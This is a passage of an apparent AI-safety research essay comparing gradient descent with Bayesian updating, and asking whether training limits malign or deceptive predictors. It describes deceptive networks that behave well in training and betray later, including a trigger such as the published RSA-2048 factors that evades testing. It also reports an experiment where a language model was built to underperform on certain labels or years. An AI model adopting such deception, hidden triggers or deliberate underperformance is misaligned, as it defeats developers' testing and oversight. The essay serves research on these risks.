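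Hennes and colleagues tested a case resembling a betrayal, though it involves no forecasts. A player repeatedly chooses heads or tails and wins by matching an opponent, who plays heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The player also has a third option that always loses. With the softmax gradient, regret (the player's total shortfall against the best single choice in hindsight) grew in proportion to the number of rounds, even when they tuned the step size for each game length. Hedge, an older algorithm that adds each option's payoff to its logit without the extra factor, had constant regret. By the switch, the gradient learner had given tails such a low probability that it was slow to raise it again.

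### Copying can widen a lead

Cohen answered Hubinger that copying True leaves a hypothesis's odds against True unchanged. This answer fails for a softmax learner, because two predictors that make the same forecast have the same p_i ÷ m, but the one with the larger share gains more.

With the starting weights in the rain example swapped, Malign has 0.40, Accurate has 0.10 and Coin has 0.50. Malign and Accurate then make identical forecasts for ten days. Over those days, Bayes' rule keeps the odds at 4 to 1 in Malign's favour, while the softmax gradient, at a learning rate of 1, raises them to about 8 to 1. If Accurate had started ahead, its lead would have grown in the same way.

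Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove a version of this for rewards. They consider a mixture of fixed policies whose shares are set by a softmax and follow the gradient in continuous time. The share of every policy with less than the highest reward goes to zero, and among policies tied for the highest, any initial lead keeps growing.

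A leader can even widen its lead over a better rival for a time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three options. When the learner started with 5 percent on the best option, 1 percent on the second and 94 percent on the third, it came close to the best policy within 100 iterations. When it started with 1 percent on the best option and 5 percent on the second, it took more than 7,000 iterations, and the best option's share fell at first. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, a hypothesis always gains on a rival that gave the observed outcome a lower probability.

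Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model that behaves much like a mixture of fixed policies. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on transcripts from two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The trained model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it only for correct answers to A questions, and it almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A questions and fell from 40 percent to zero on B questions, although the questions were the same apart from their labels.

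In another version, the researchers marked each task with a year. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. This resembles a set of malign hypotheses with different betrayal dates, where each round of training removes only those whose date has come. The researchers designed the model to behave this way, so the experiment shows that such selection can happen inside a network, but not that it happens in ordinary training.

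### Updates that multiply

Several changes to the update rule remove the multiplication by the predictor's own share. The simplest is exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each share by e^(learning rate × p_i ÷ m) and then rescales the shares to sum to 1. With this change, a true predictor with a low share recovers in about as many steps as it would under Bayesian updating.

The match with Bayes' rule is still imperfect, because e^(p_i ÷ m) grows much faster than p_i ÷ m. At the first betrayal in the earlier table, True had about a thousandth of the weight and gave the event a probability about 336 times the mixture's. One exponentiated step at a learning rate of 1 would multiply True's odds by more than e^300. A malign hypothesis with a tiny share could gain as much from one lucky forecast. Hedge avoids this if each predictor's payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the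 outcome, which makes Hedge identical to Bayes' rule at a learning rate of 1.

Natural gradient also gives exactly Bayes' rule. Ordinary gradient descent measures the length of a step by how far the parameters move, while natural gradient measures it by how much the probability distribution changes. Applied to the shares, it changes w_i by

learning rate × w_i × (p_i ÷ m − 1)

At a learning rate of 1, the new share is w_i × p_i ÷ m, which is the posterior. The share therefore changes by w_i × (p_i ÷ m − 1). The softmax step changes the logit by this amount instead, and the softmax then multiplies the change by the share a second time.

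The continuous form of this update is known in biology as the replicator equation, in which each type's proportion of a population grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) matches the discrete form to Bayes' rule term by term, with the population as the prior, fitness as the probability given to the evidence, and the next generation as the posterior. Harper also identifies the continuous equation as a natural gradient.

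Recent papers disagree about whether following the replicator equation amounts to Bayesian updating. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) treats the equation as a Bayesian update. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) repeats a caution from the statistician Cosma Shalizi that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, but not everything that follows the equation is Bayesian updating. Many processes combine proportional growth with rescaling and have nothing to do with inference. Shalizi's caution seems right for the budget argument, because a network could shift influence multiplicatively among its parts based on something other than each part's own accuracy.

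### Squared weights

Natural gradient on the shares requires a developer who knows which predictors have shares. Ordinary gradient descent can produce multiplicative updates without that knowledge if influence depends on the square of an adjustable number. Suppose w = u² and gradient descent adjusts u in very small steps. The loss changes with u at 2u times the rate at which it changes with w, so u moves at −2u × (dL/dw). Since w changes at 2u times the speed of u,

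dw/dt = −4u² × (dL/dw) = −4w × (dL/dw)

The update is multiplicative because w changes at a rate proportional to w itself. Amid and Warmuth prove a general theorem that covers this case in *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent* (2020). They use w = u²/4, which removes the factor of 4. To keep the weights summing to 1, they add a projection that cancels any change in the total.

Another way is to divide each square by the sum of the squares, which is a case of the escort transform. According to *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021), training with the escort transform provably escapes quickly from a state where one option has nearly all the probability. With very small steps, this method again gives the replicator equation, with no projection. The table compares the updates on both earlier examples. The squares initially sum to 1, and their learning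 rate is 1/4 to offset the 4 in the formula.

| Update | Steps from odds of 2^-20 to even odds | Malign's odds against Accurate after day eleven (1 to 4 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, or natural gradient at rate 1 | 20 | 1 to 360 |
| Softmax gradient at rate 1 | about 524,300 | 1 to 6 |
| Exponentiated gradient at rate 1 | 15 | 1 to 14 |
| Normalised squares at rate 1/4 | 18 | 1 to 20 |

Exponentiated gradient and squared weights therefore fix slow recovery but still underpenalise a blatantly false forecast. Amid and Warmuth's equivalence between them holds only in continuous time, and *Linear programming using diagonal linear networks* (2023) notes that the two updates differ at any finite step size. A finite step multiplies u by 1 + a, so it multiplies the weight u² by (1 + a)², which is less than the e^(2a) that exponentiated gradient would give. Amid and Warmuth report that the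 discrete updates still stay close in many important cases, and they leave open the general conditions under which this happens.

Squared weights also share a weakness with Bayesian priors. If u is exactly zero, its gradient is zero, so u stays at zero even if a larger w would reduce the loss. Similarly, a true hypothesis with zero prior weight stays at zero regardless of the evidence.

### From squares to layers

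Squares matter because something like them occurs in ordinary networks. A signal that passes through two layers is multiplied by one weight in each, so its influence on the output is a product of two weights. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studies a simple two-layer network in which each input has its own path to the output. If the two weights on a path start with the same magnitude, their magnitudes stay equal throughout training, so their product behaves like a square.

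To allow negative influence, each input gets two paths, one that adds and one that subtracts. Its net influence is β = w₊² − w₋². Both numbers start at the same value α, so the paths cancel and the network initially outputs zero. Each input could be the output of a fixed predictor, which makes β that predictor's influence. The product of w₊ and w₋ stays constant as training proceeds, and from this it follows that

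dβ/dt = −4 × √(β² + 4α⁴) × (dL/dβ)

If α is small compared with β, the speed is proportional to the size of β, as in a multiplicative update. With α at 0.01, for example, a predictor with influence 1 responds 5,000 times faster to the same gradient than one with influence zero. If α is large, the speed hardly depends on β. With α at 1, the predictor with influence 1 responds only about 12 percent faster.

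The scale of the starting weights, which a developer may choose for unrelated reasons, partly determines how Bayesian the updates look and also affects where training ends. Among the solutions that fit the data perfectly, small starting weights lead to the one with the smallest sum of absolute influences, which usually relies on few inputs, while large starting weights lead to the one with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads influence widely. Woodworth and colleagues' bounds suggest that getting close to the solution with the smallest absolute sum can require exponentially small starting weights, so a typical network may well end up between the two.

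This both helps and hurts the budget argument. The square root never reaches zero, so a predictor with no net influence can still recover. This means an honest part can always regain influence, unlike a hypothesis with no prior weight. But a large α removes the multiplicative penalty, so an influential malign part loses a fixed amount of influence instead of a fixed fraction.

### Adding logits

All the mixtures so far averaged probabilities to make a forecast. The small rain network in the introduction instead added its units' contributions and then converted the total into a probability. In such a network, each part adds to the logits of the possible outcomes. Since e^(a + b) = e^a × e^b, adding logits multiplies probabilities, which are then rescaled.

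Suppose Accurate gives rain a probability of 0.9 and Malign gives it 0.01. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, averaging the probabilities gives 0.72, and adding the logits with the same numbers as coefficients gives 0.70. If Malign instead gives rain a probability of one in a trillion, the average is still 0.72, because Accurate's share guarantees at least 0.8 × 0.9, but adding the logits gives 0.02.

In a Bayesian mixture, a hypothesis with a fifth of the weight can reduce the probability of any outcome by at most a fifth. This limit is one of the main protections in the Bayesian argument, and it is lost when a network's parts add to logits, because even a part with a small coefficient can have a very large effect if its output is extreme enough.

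Cancellation weakens the limit further. If a malign part pushes the logit of rain down by 3 on certain days, gradient descent can correct the forecast by shrinking that part or by training another part to push up by 3 on the same days. The second correction lowers the loss but leaves the malign part as strong as before. If the compensating part responds to something that is present in training and absent later, the malign push returns at full strength. A Bayesian mixture cannot offset a hypothesis this way while leaving its influence intact, because the mixture's weights are positive and sum to 1. The two paths in Woodworth and colleagues' network also start out cancelling, but the growth of one shrinks the other because both carry the same input. Parts with different inputs need not behave this way.

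Gradient descent also assigns credit differently from Bayes' rule, which scores each hypothesis on its own forecast. When parts of a network add to the same logits, gradient descent credits each part by whether a larger contribution from it would have improved the combined forecast. An accurate part gains nothing when the others already have the forecast right, an effect related to gradient starvation.

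Yet adding logits tightens the limit in one respect, because the factor of a predictor's own share disappears. If the developer adjusts the coefficients directly, each one changes by

learning rate × (1 − the network's probability for what happened) × the part's logit for what happened

Suppose Malign has a coefficient of 1 and gives rain a probability of 0.1 every day, while True has a coefficient of 0 and gives it 0.9. If it rains every day and the learning rate is 0.1, True's coefficient overtakes Malign's in three days. A more extreme false forecast also lowers a part's coefficient more, roughly in proportion to its log loss, so the softmax ceiling no longer applies either. But if a coefficient is itself a product of weights in several layers, how fast it changes again depends on its size, and a part with very little influence may recover slowly.

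### When training rewrites the predictors

The last favourable assumption is that the predictors stay fixed. In a mixture, each predictor's parameters receive the gradient they would get if the predictor were trained alone, multiplied by its posterior share. This share also appears in expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting mixtures, which adjusts each component mostly to fit the observations for which its share is high. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) calls the share a component's responsibility for an observation.

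Malign's posterior share after day eleven is about 0.3 percent, so the correction to its parameters is about 360 times weaker than if it had made the forecast alone. Bayes' rule doesn't correct Malign either, but it cuts the hypothesis's weight drastically. A learner that used the softmax gradient to train both the shares and the predictors would cut Malign's weight only from 20 to 14 percent and would barely correct its parameters.

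When the parts of a network add to its logits, each part receives a correction equal to the whole network's error multiplied by that part's coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.2 and a forecast of 0.70, Malign would receive about 22 times the correction it receives in the mixture. Gradient descent might then remove the false forecast. That would be a tighter limit than any in the Bayesian argument, because a Bayesian learner can reduce a malign hypothesis's weight but cannot change what the hypothesis predicts.

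The outcome then depends on how far the correction extends. Suppose a part is accurate except on days 11 and 40. If gradient descent corrects day 11 and the correction carries over to day 40, the danger is gone. If it corrects only day 11, the part keeps its influence and still makes its second false forecast, whereas Bayes' rule would have cut its odds by a factor of 90 long before day 40.

Training the predictors together with their shares can also concentrate influence on whichever part starts ahead. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, analyse a simplified version of attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different words. Their model is a sum of trainable vectors weighted by softmax shares. The shares start equal, but some vectors match a fixed target better than others. Under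 continuous gradient descent on a logistic loss, the initial ranking never changes, the gaps between the vectors' scores keep growing, and the top vector's share approaches 1, even though many less concentrated solutions would fit equally well. This happens because the vectors and shares are trained together, so a vector with a larger share improves faster, which in turn makes its share grow faster.

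Every vector in this model learns the same target, so none is malign, and the theorem is about concentration rather than honesty. But the model suggests that the starting order may matter. If a malign part started with a small lead and predicted accurately throughout training, the same feedback could leave the honest parts with almost no share by the time the malign part made a false prediction.

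The exact match between natural gradient and Bayes' rule also breaks when gradient descent rewrites the predictors. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* notes that the Bayesian analogy covers only selection without mutation, in infinite populations. Gradient descent on the predictors is a kind of mutation, though a directed one. After enough training, a predictor may have little in common with the version that gained its share of influence, in which case that share no longer reflects how well its current rule has predicted.

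## Comparisons of trained networks with Bayesian posteriors

Even if the individual steps of gradient descent rarely match Bayes' rule, the finished network might still resemble what Bayesian inference would have produced from the same data. Researchers who call SGD "approximately Bayesian" usually mean this kind of resemblance. It can take at least three forms, some of which protect much better against malign hypotheses than others.

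### Mixture, single draw or MAP hypothesis

Suppose 1,100 hypotheses still have posterior weight after the town's learner has seen all its training data. A thousand are honest and each have 0.09 percent of the weight, or 90 percent in total. The other hundred are malign and each have 0.1 percent, or 10 percent in total. Every hypothesis gives rain a probability of 0.9 each day, except that each malign one gives it 0.01 on one particular day. It rains every day, and the town closes its barrier when the forecast probability of rain exceeds 0.75.

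A network trained on the same data might forecast the weighted average of all 1,100 hypotheses, as the mixture does. If every malign hypothesis then forecast 0.01 on the same day, the network's forecast would fall from 0.90 to 0.81 and the barrier would still close. The malign hypotheses could not push it lower than 0.81, because the honest hypotheses contribute that much by themselves.

The network might instead be a single draw from the posterior, with training picking one hypothesis at random with probability equal to its weight. The network then has a 10 percent chance of being malign. If it is, it forecasts 0.01 on its chosen day and nothing offsets that forecast. Posterior weight limits the chance of drawing a malign network but not the influence of that network once drawn. A developer who copies the network to a thousand towns has still made only one draw, so there is a 10 percent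 chance that all thousand barriers stay open.

The last possibility is that the network is the MAP hypothesis, the single hypothesis with the most posterior weight. Each malign hypothesis has slightly more weight than each honest one, so the network would then be certain to be malign, even though honest hypotheses together hold nine-tenths of the weight.

| If the network is | Forecast on the day all malign hypotheses give 0.01 | Chance that the barrier stays open |
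|---|---|---|
| the mixture | 0.81 | 0 |
| one draw | 0.90 or 0.01 | 10 percent |
| the MAP hypothesis | 0.01 | 100 percent |

The mixture does not always give the best result on the day itself. With 20 percent of the weight on malign hypotheses, its forecast would be 0.72 and the barrier would certainly stay open, while a single hypothesis drawn from the posterior would leave it open only one time in five. Under MAP, malign hypotheses either determine the forecast completely or have no influence on it. They would have had none here if each honest hypothesis had carried slightly more weight than each malign one.

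The gap widens if the learner keeps updating. Suppose the malign hypotheses give their false forecasts on successive days, one hypothesis per day, and the MAP hypothesis is always the one giving its false forecast that day. A learner that relies on the MAP hypothesis then makes a hundred false forecasts in a row and accumulates about 650 bits of excess log loss. The mixture's total excess loss over the honest forecast can never exceed 0.15 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 1/0.9.

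Cohen gave the general version in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The error bound for a full mixture grows with the logarithm of one over the truth's prior weight, but the bound for MAP prediction grows with one over the weight itself. If the truth has a prior weight of 1/N, nearly N false hypotheses could rank above it, and MAP prediction could use each in turn and make an error each time. For a weight of 2^-20, that allows more than a million false forecasts, while the mixture's limit is 20 bits. Cohen thought such a sequence preposterous in practice, but the worst case is the relevant one if the errors are deliberate.

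All of these figures change when the developer stops training, as developers often do before they release a model. A frozen mixture still limits the malign hypotheses to a tenth of each forecast, but they no longer lose weight when they mislead, so they could lower the forecast to 0.81 every day indefinitely. A frozen draw or MAP hypothesis keeps full control of the forecasts. The Bayesian argument that false forecasts use up influence therefore requires a learner that keeps learning while people rely on it.

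### How noise separates the cases

The same mathematics can produce any of the three, depending on how the developer uses it. *MCMC* (2025) contrasts SGD, which looks for a single set of weights that minimizes the loss, with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which aims to sample from the posterior. If the loss includes a term for the prior (often a penalty on large weights), the weights that minimize it are the MAP estimate.

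The Langevin method changes the update slightly. According to *BayesDLL* (2023), each step moves the weights by half the step size times the gradient of the log posterior, estimated from a small batch of data, and then adds random noise whose standard deviation is the square root of the step size. The noise keeps the weights from settling. In the ideal case, after enough steps, the share of time the weights spend in any region of weight space matches that region's posterior probability. One snapshot of the network is then a single draw from the posterior, and averaging the forecasts of many snapshots approximates the mixture.

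A step takes about as much computation as an ordinary SGD step, but storing the snapshots is difficult for large networks. A thousand snapshots of a network with a billion weights would take up two terabytes at two bytes per weight. The developer could save space by averaging the snapshots' weights into a single network, but that network's forecasts may differ from the average of the snapshots' forecasts.

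Ordinary SGD is noisy because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) works out when this noise would make SGD sample from the posterior. The noise would have to be equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights, and its strength would have to correspond to a "temperature" of 1. With a constant learning rate, SGD first heads for an optimum and then fluctuates around it, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows how to tune these fluctuations so that they approximate the posterior. However, the approximation is centred on one optimum, so if the honest and malign solutions lie far apart, fluctuations around one give no information about the posterior probability of the other.

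The difference between a draw and the MAP setting can also be described geometrically. *A Bayesian Perspective* shows that the probability of drawing weights near a particular minimum depends on the evidence for that minimum, which reflects its width as well as its depth. The thousand honest hypotheses in the town's posterior are like a broad minimum, and the malign ones are like narrow minima that are slightly deeper. A random draw usually lands in the broad minimum, while a perfect optimiser ends up in a narrow one. It therefore matters a great deal whether SGD behaves more like a sampler or an optimiser, and the noise in real training isn't enough to show which.

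### Hubinger and Kosoy on what SGD inherits

Hubinger and Kosoy disagreed about a similar point in the 2021 discussion of Cohen's post. Hubinger at first took Cohen's Bayesian learner to represent the trained network, and objected that nobody can guarantee that a trained network is a perfect Bayesian. Another participant explained that the learner represented the training process, which selects among models. Hubinger then agreed that the analysis was relevant, but still expected most of the danger to come from the ways SGD departs from ideal Bayesian updating.

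Hubinger's reason was that he expected developers to get more from a local search than from a method that tracks every hypothesis, for any given amount of computing power. Cohen's learner gets its guarantees by keeping a massive set of hypotheses and tracking how well each one does. SGD is a local search, which starts from one network and repeatedly changes it slightly. But a local search finds only the easiest model to reach that behaves well in training, and relying on that model not to be deceptive is like relying on the MAP hypothesis not to be deceptive.

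Kosoy rejected the sharp division between Bayesian learning and SGD, arguing that any effective learning algorithm approximates Bayesian inference in that it needs only a reasonable amount of data to learn well, relative to some sufficiently rich prior. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a learner with this sort of guarantee that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, and its excess error over any predictor within those limits is at most that predictor's description length in bits. Kosoy conceded that it would not be trivial to prove something similar for a practical algorithm and then add a safe rule for when to ask for help.

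Hubinger accepted that SGD must be doing something approximately Bayesian but denied that useful properties such as error bounds follow from this. If SGD in effect selects the MAP model under some kind of simplicity prior, it gives the developer only one model, but the consensus rule needs several of the most probable models.

I think both claims can hold at once. A bound on how much data a learner needs concerns how soon its errors become rare. The town's MAP learner could pass any test of this that uses data from before the first malign day. So Kosoy's claim is compatible with SGD resembling the mixture, the draw or the MAP hypothesis, but the budget argument depends on which of them it resembles.

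Cohen raised a different possibility, that a trained network might itself evaluate several models of the world within a single forward pass (one run from input to output), even if SGD only ever updates one network. The mixture would then be inside the network, where experiments on its parts could look for it. Cohen also suggested that learning algorithms with proven error bounds might be a safer basis for advanced AI than ordinary neural networks, which lack such bounds. Hubinger doubted that Gated Linear Networks, the alternative Cohen named, would help.

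### The prior that networks have

Even if a network behaved as a perfect Bayesian, how well that protected people would depend on its prior. That prior comes from the network's architecture and the distribution of its starting weights, and it need not resemble the universal prior over programs that began the debate. In the comments on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Hubinger argued that the prior of neural networks might be malign even if the universal prior were not, and doubted that there was much connection between the two. Hubinger saw the main problem as the likelihood that whatever prior developers use in practice will be malign.

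Hubinger gave a reason for expecting this in the exchange with Kosoy. If two networks search for the best action by the same method and differ only in their goals, their descriptions differ in length by about as much as their goals do. An honest network needs the whole intended goal, which is probably complicated. A deceptive network can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, because for nearly any goal it can work out that behaving well in training serves that goal. Under a prior that favours short descriptions, the deceptive network therefore starts with a higher probability than the honest one, and it stays more probable throughout training.

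This assumes that the network plans and that the search procedure is equally complex in both. A pure predictor might need no goal, in which case the comparison would not apply. Kosoy accepted that the model explains failures when deployment differs from training, but not failures when both come from the same distribution.

In response to the point about priors, Demski said that if the universal prior were benign and networks were not, there would be a strong case for replacing networks with more direct approximations of the universal prior, although this would mean giving up a lot.

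*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* credits "Paul" (presumably Christiano) with the opposing view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. Weight sharing means using the same weights at several points in a computation. Without it, every step needs its own correctly set weights, which heavily penalises long computations such as simulating a civilisation or planning a betrayal. The essay leaves open whether networks with weight sharing are benign. Today's language models are in this group, because a transformer applies the same weights at each position in a text.

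### A million trained networks

The best-known direct comparison of SGD with a posterior, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), used small networks. It tested whether SGD finds each possible solution about as often as Bayesian inference would. In the main experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. The researchers trained a million networks from different random starting weights and stopped each one when it classified every training image correctly.

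To count how often training reached the same solution, the researchers treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images. That leaves 2^100 possible functions, or about 10^30. The prior probability of a function was the chance that a network with random weights would express it. The posterior kept only functions that fit the training data, and the researchers sampled it a million times using a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that exactly describes the outputs of infinitely wide random networks.

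The two distributions were similar. A few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability in both, and their frequencies in the two samples were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the posterior samples. The average error on the test images was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the posterior.

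Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimisers, with networks designed for images, and on datasets of film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere. They concluded that networks generalise well mainly because of the prior of the untrained network, rather than a special property of SGD. They also reported smaller differences that depend on settings such as batch size and learning rate.

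This is evidence for the single-draw reading, because each training run ended in one function and the posterior matched how often each function appeared across a million runs. The experiment did not test whether any one network behaves like a mixture. It also compared only the functions reached at the end of training, so it cannot show whether influence moves between competing predictors at the Bayesian rate during training.

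The agreement is also weakest for functions that are rare under the posterior, which matter most to a safety argument. About 2.3 percent of the SGD runs, or 23,000 networks, ended in functions that never appeared among the million posterior samples. The published percentages imply that those samples contained at most about 1,350 different functions, so at most about 0.14 percent of the samples were functions that appeared exactly once. A standard estimate puts the total posterior probability of all the missing functions at no more than that fraction. SGD therefore reached these functions at least fifteen times as often as posterior sampling would have.

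There is no reason to think any of them were malign. But a developer who calculated that malign functions made up one millionth of the posterior probability could not conclude that SGD has a one-in-a-million chance of finding one.

This design also could not detect most malign networks. A network that misbehaves only when an image contains a certain mark would count as the same function as a benign one unless the mark appeared among the 100 test images. A million runs would also probably miss any given function with a probability of one in a billion. The errors looked independent, which is mildly reassuring: the chance of misclassifying several test images together was roughly the product of the chances for each. But nothing in the training favored coordinated errors.

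Mingard and colleagues also tested the neural tangent kernel, a theory that approximates gradient descent on infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps. Weighted by probability, it found only 65.8 percent of the functions that SGD found, and it strongly favoured one function that made two errors. Its results were more concentrated than those of real SGD, which gives some support to the MAP reading. The researchers suspected that the tiny steps caused this but had not established it.

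They also note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences between Bayesian networks and SGD when they approximated the posterior of finite networks by random sampling instead of assuming infinite width. If that result better describes real networks, they are drawn from a distribution other than the posterior, and the 10 percent in the town's example can no longer be used to estimate how likely a malign network is.

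### Repeating the training run

If each SGD run makes a single draw, a developer could do several runs and compare the resulting networks. Demski describes this as the deep-learning version of the consensus rule. The networks from, for example, 100 training runs with different starting weights and settings replace the hypotheses that the rule keeps. For this to work, at least one of the networks has to be honest and always accurate.

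The obvious drawback is a hundredfold increase in computation. Demski estimates that about 10 runs would be enough if each had a 10 percent chance of producing a safe system, and about 10,000 if the chance were 0.01 percent. Those numbers of runs would produce one safe system on average, but ten independent runs at 10 percent each have only a 65 percent chance of including at least one. Reaching 99 percent takes 44 runs, or about 46,000 if each run's chance is 0.01 percent. Christiano pointed out in the earlier discussion that every later forecast also takes more computation, because the developer has to run all the networks each time.

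A much bigger problem than cost is that the training runs may not be independent. Suppose a developer thinks each run has a 10 percent chance of producing a safe network. If the runs are independent, the chance that a hundred of them all fail is about 1 in 40,000. But the developer may instead be unsure whether the training method works at all, with a 10 percent chance that it always succeeds and a 90 percent chance that it never does. A hundred runs then have the same 10 percent chance of producing a safe network as one run. Demski thinks the uncertainty is probably "almost entirely correlated" in this way.

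The three readings lead to the same conclusion about the town. If each run is an independent draw from its posterior, the chance that ten networks are all malign is one in ten billion. If each run finds the MAP hypothesis, all ten are the same malign network, so they agree perfectly.

Kosoy suggested that random starting weights, or noise added during training, might make a MAP-like search return something like the top N models. Hubinger answered that models from the same basic training process are probably highly correlated, and cited evidence that large networks vary little between runs, and even less as they get larger.

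The digit experiment supports both of them in part. SGD reached many different functions, which a pure MAP search would not. But a few dozen functions dominated, and some test images were far more likely to be misclassified than others, so separate runs tended to make the same mistakes. This is unimportant for an ordinary classifier, but it is the failure that matters for the consensus rule, because networks that make the same mistake agree with each other.

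Another commenter on Cohen's post expected networks to share "correlated weirdnesses" because they share a prior, but still felt safer with an ensemble than with one model. Cohen agreed that such an ensemble could have correlated errors and claimed to have solved the problem only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

Kosoy also proposed a more targeted test. For each forecast, the developer would train a second network to make the opposite forecast while still fitting the data, then compare the two networks' training times and the sizes of their weights. If the opposite forecast were almost as easy to learn, the data would not have settled the question, and the system should ask for help. This test searches directly for a dissenting hypothesis, where random training runs may miss it. But it needs a new training run for each forecast, and it assumes that ease of training is a good proxy for posterior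 weight.

### Confidence from a Gaussian process

Kosoy also suggested taking confidence estimates from the kind of Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues used. When a network is very wide and its weights are random, its outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A developer can use standard formulas to condition that distribution on the training data, which gives a forecast and a variance for any new input. This requires no training runs, so it avoids the problem of correlated runs. The system would ask for help whenever the variance was too high.

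In the simplest version, the variance depends on how the new input relates to the training inputs, not on the answers in the training data. It would be high on day eleven if the town's instruments gave unusual readings, and low if the day looked ordinary. Low variance means that functions whose forecast suddenly changes that day have little weight under the random-network prior.

That is useful only if the trained network behaves like a draw from this posterior, because the developer takes the confidence estimate from the posterior and the forecast from the network. The 23,000 digit networks outside the posterior sample suggest that trained networks don't always behave this way, and a malign network could be one of the exceptions.

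The method also assumes that infinitely wide networks model the real one well and that their prior is benign. The exact formulas use a table with a row and a column for each training example, and the computation grows with roughly the cube of the number of examples, so a thousand times more data takes about a billion times more computation. Approximations need less computation but further weaken the connection with the posterior.

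### Practising in invented worlds

A third idea of Kosoy's was to train a network to recognise its own uncertainty. The network would practise in a huge number of synthetic environments, which the developer samples from a simplicity prior with a limit on computing time. Because the developer invents each environment, the true probabilities are known and can be used to score the forecasts:

reward = 1 − (1 − δ) × the largest value of (p + ε) ÷ (q + ε) over all outcomes

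Here p is the network's probability for an outcome, q is the true probability, and δ and ε are small numbers. Asking for help earns zero. With δ at 0.1 and ε negligible, a perfect forecast earns 0.1, while Malign's false forecast, which gives dry weather a probability of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.1, earns about −7.9. The network therefore gains from forecasting only when it has good reason to be confident. Kosoy thought the formula was probably not quite right but that something like it might work.

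Hubinger objected that training a network on a reward does not guarantee that the network ends up pursuing it. Kosoy answered that the developer could check by running the network in each of n synthetic environments for as long as it will operate after release. If it never failed, the chance of failure after release would fall to about 1/n.

Hubinger replied that this works for a network that betrays at random, but not for one that betrays only when given a particular signal. The standard example is RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. A network could behave well until its input contained the number's factors, and developers could not test for this without knowing the factors.

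Kosoy answered that a network trained only on synthetic environments would receive no such signal, because the real world would look like one more sample from the same prior. This argument again assumes realizability, and Hubinger doubted that any competitive system could be kept that ignorant of the real world. Access to internet text alone would let it work out the year and whether anyone had factored RSA-2048. Kosoy thought that a network could learn general skills from synthetic data and then need little real data. Hubinger expected later training on real data to override any good habits.

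### LawZero's trained posterior

The most recent of these proposals tries to build the posterior into the training objective. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI. Researchers at the AI safety research organisation LawZero and their co-authors would train a single network to answer questions of the form "how probable is this statement, given that one?" with the answers that a Bayesian posterior would give. Although the system would be one network, its answers would average over many hypotheses.

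The training data would present direct measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim made by a particular source. The network would have to judge how likely each claim is to be true, so it would learn to explain what people say instead of imitating it.

The second requirement is that training never rewards or selects a network for the effects of its answers on the world. This excludes both reinforcement learning on real outcomes and choosing between saved versions of the network by how they performed after release. Finally, a guardrail withholds any answer that appears too likely to cause harm, based on the network's own estimates.

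Bengio and colleagues then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous network, meaning one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail. They sort all possible networks into bands with similar loss and define two quantities:

- R is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band, when the networks come from the random starting distribution.
- C is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band.

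The chance of a dangerous network is at most C × R, because the dangerous fraction is at most C × R in every band where training could end, and the average over bands cannot exceed that limit. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

This is a single-draw guarantee. It limits how likely training is to produce a dangerous network, but not what such a network would do. The hard part is showing that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but measure neither.

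For R, they argue that serious harm requires a network to underestimate danger either in a coordinated way across many questions or by a very large amount, and that few random networks would do so. I find this less convincing for networks that plan. In Hubinger's deceptive network, one simple goal generates all the false answers, so they don't each require a separate coincidence. Mingard and colleagues' results also show that counting patterns of answers can be a misleading way to judge rarity. More than half of the 2^100 possible labellings get about half of the test images wrong, yet trained networks almost never produce one, because the prior favours simple functions so strongly. The prior could also favour a coordinated pattern of deception if that pattern has a simple cause.

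Bengio and colleagues would reply that a dangerous network's answers must differ from the posterior's, which raises its loss. But the bound holds only if dangerous networks are rare within every loss band that training passes through, including the low-loss bands where only small or infrequent errors remain.

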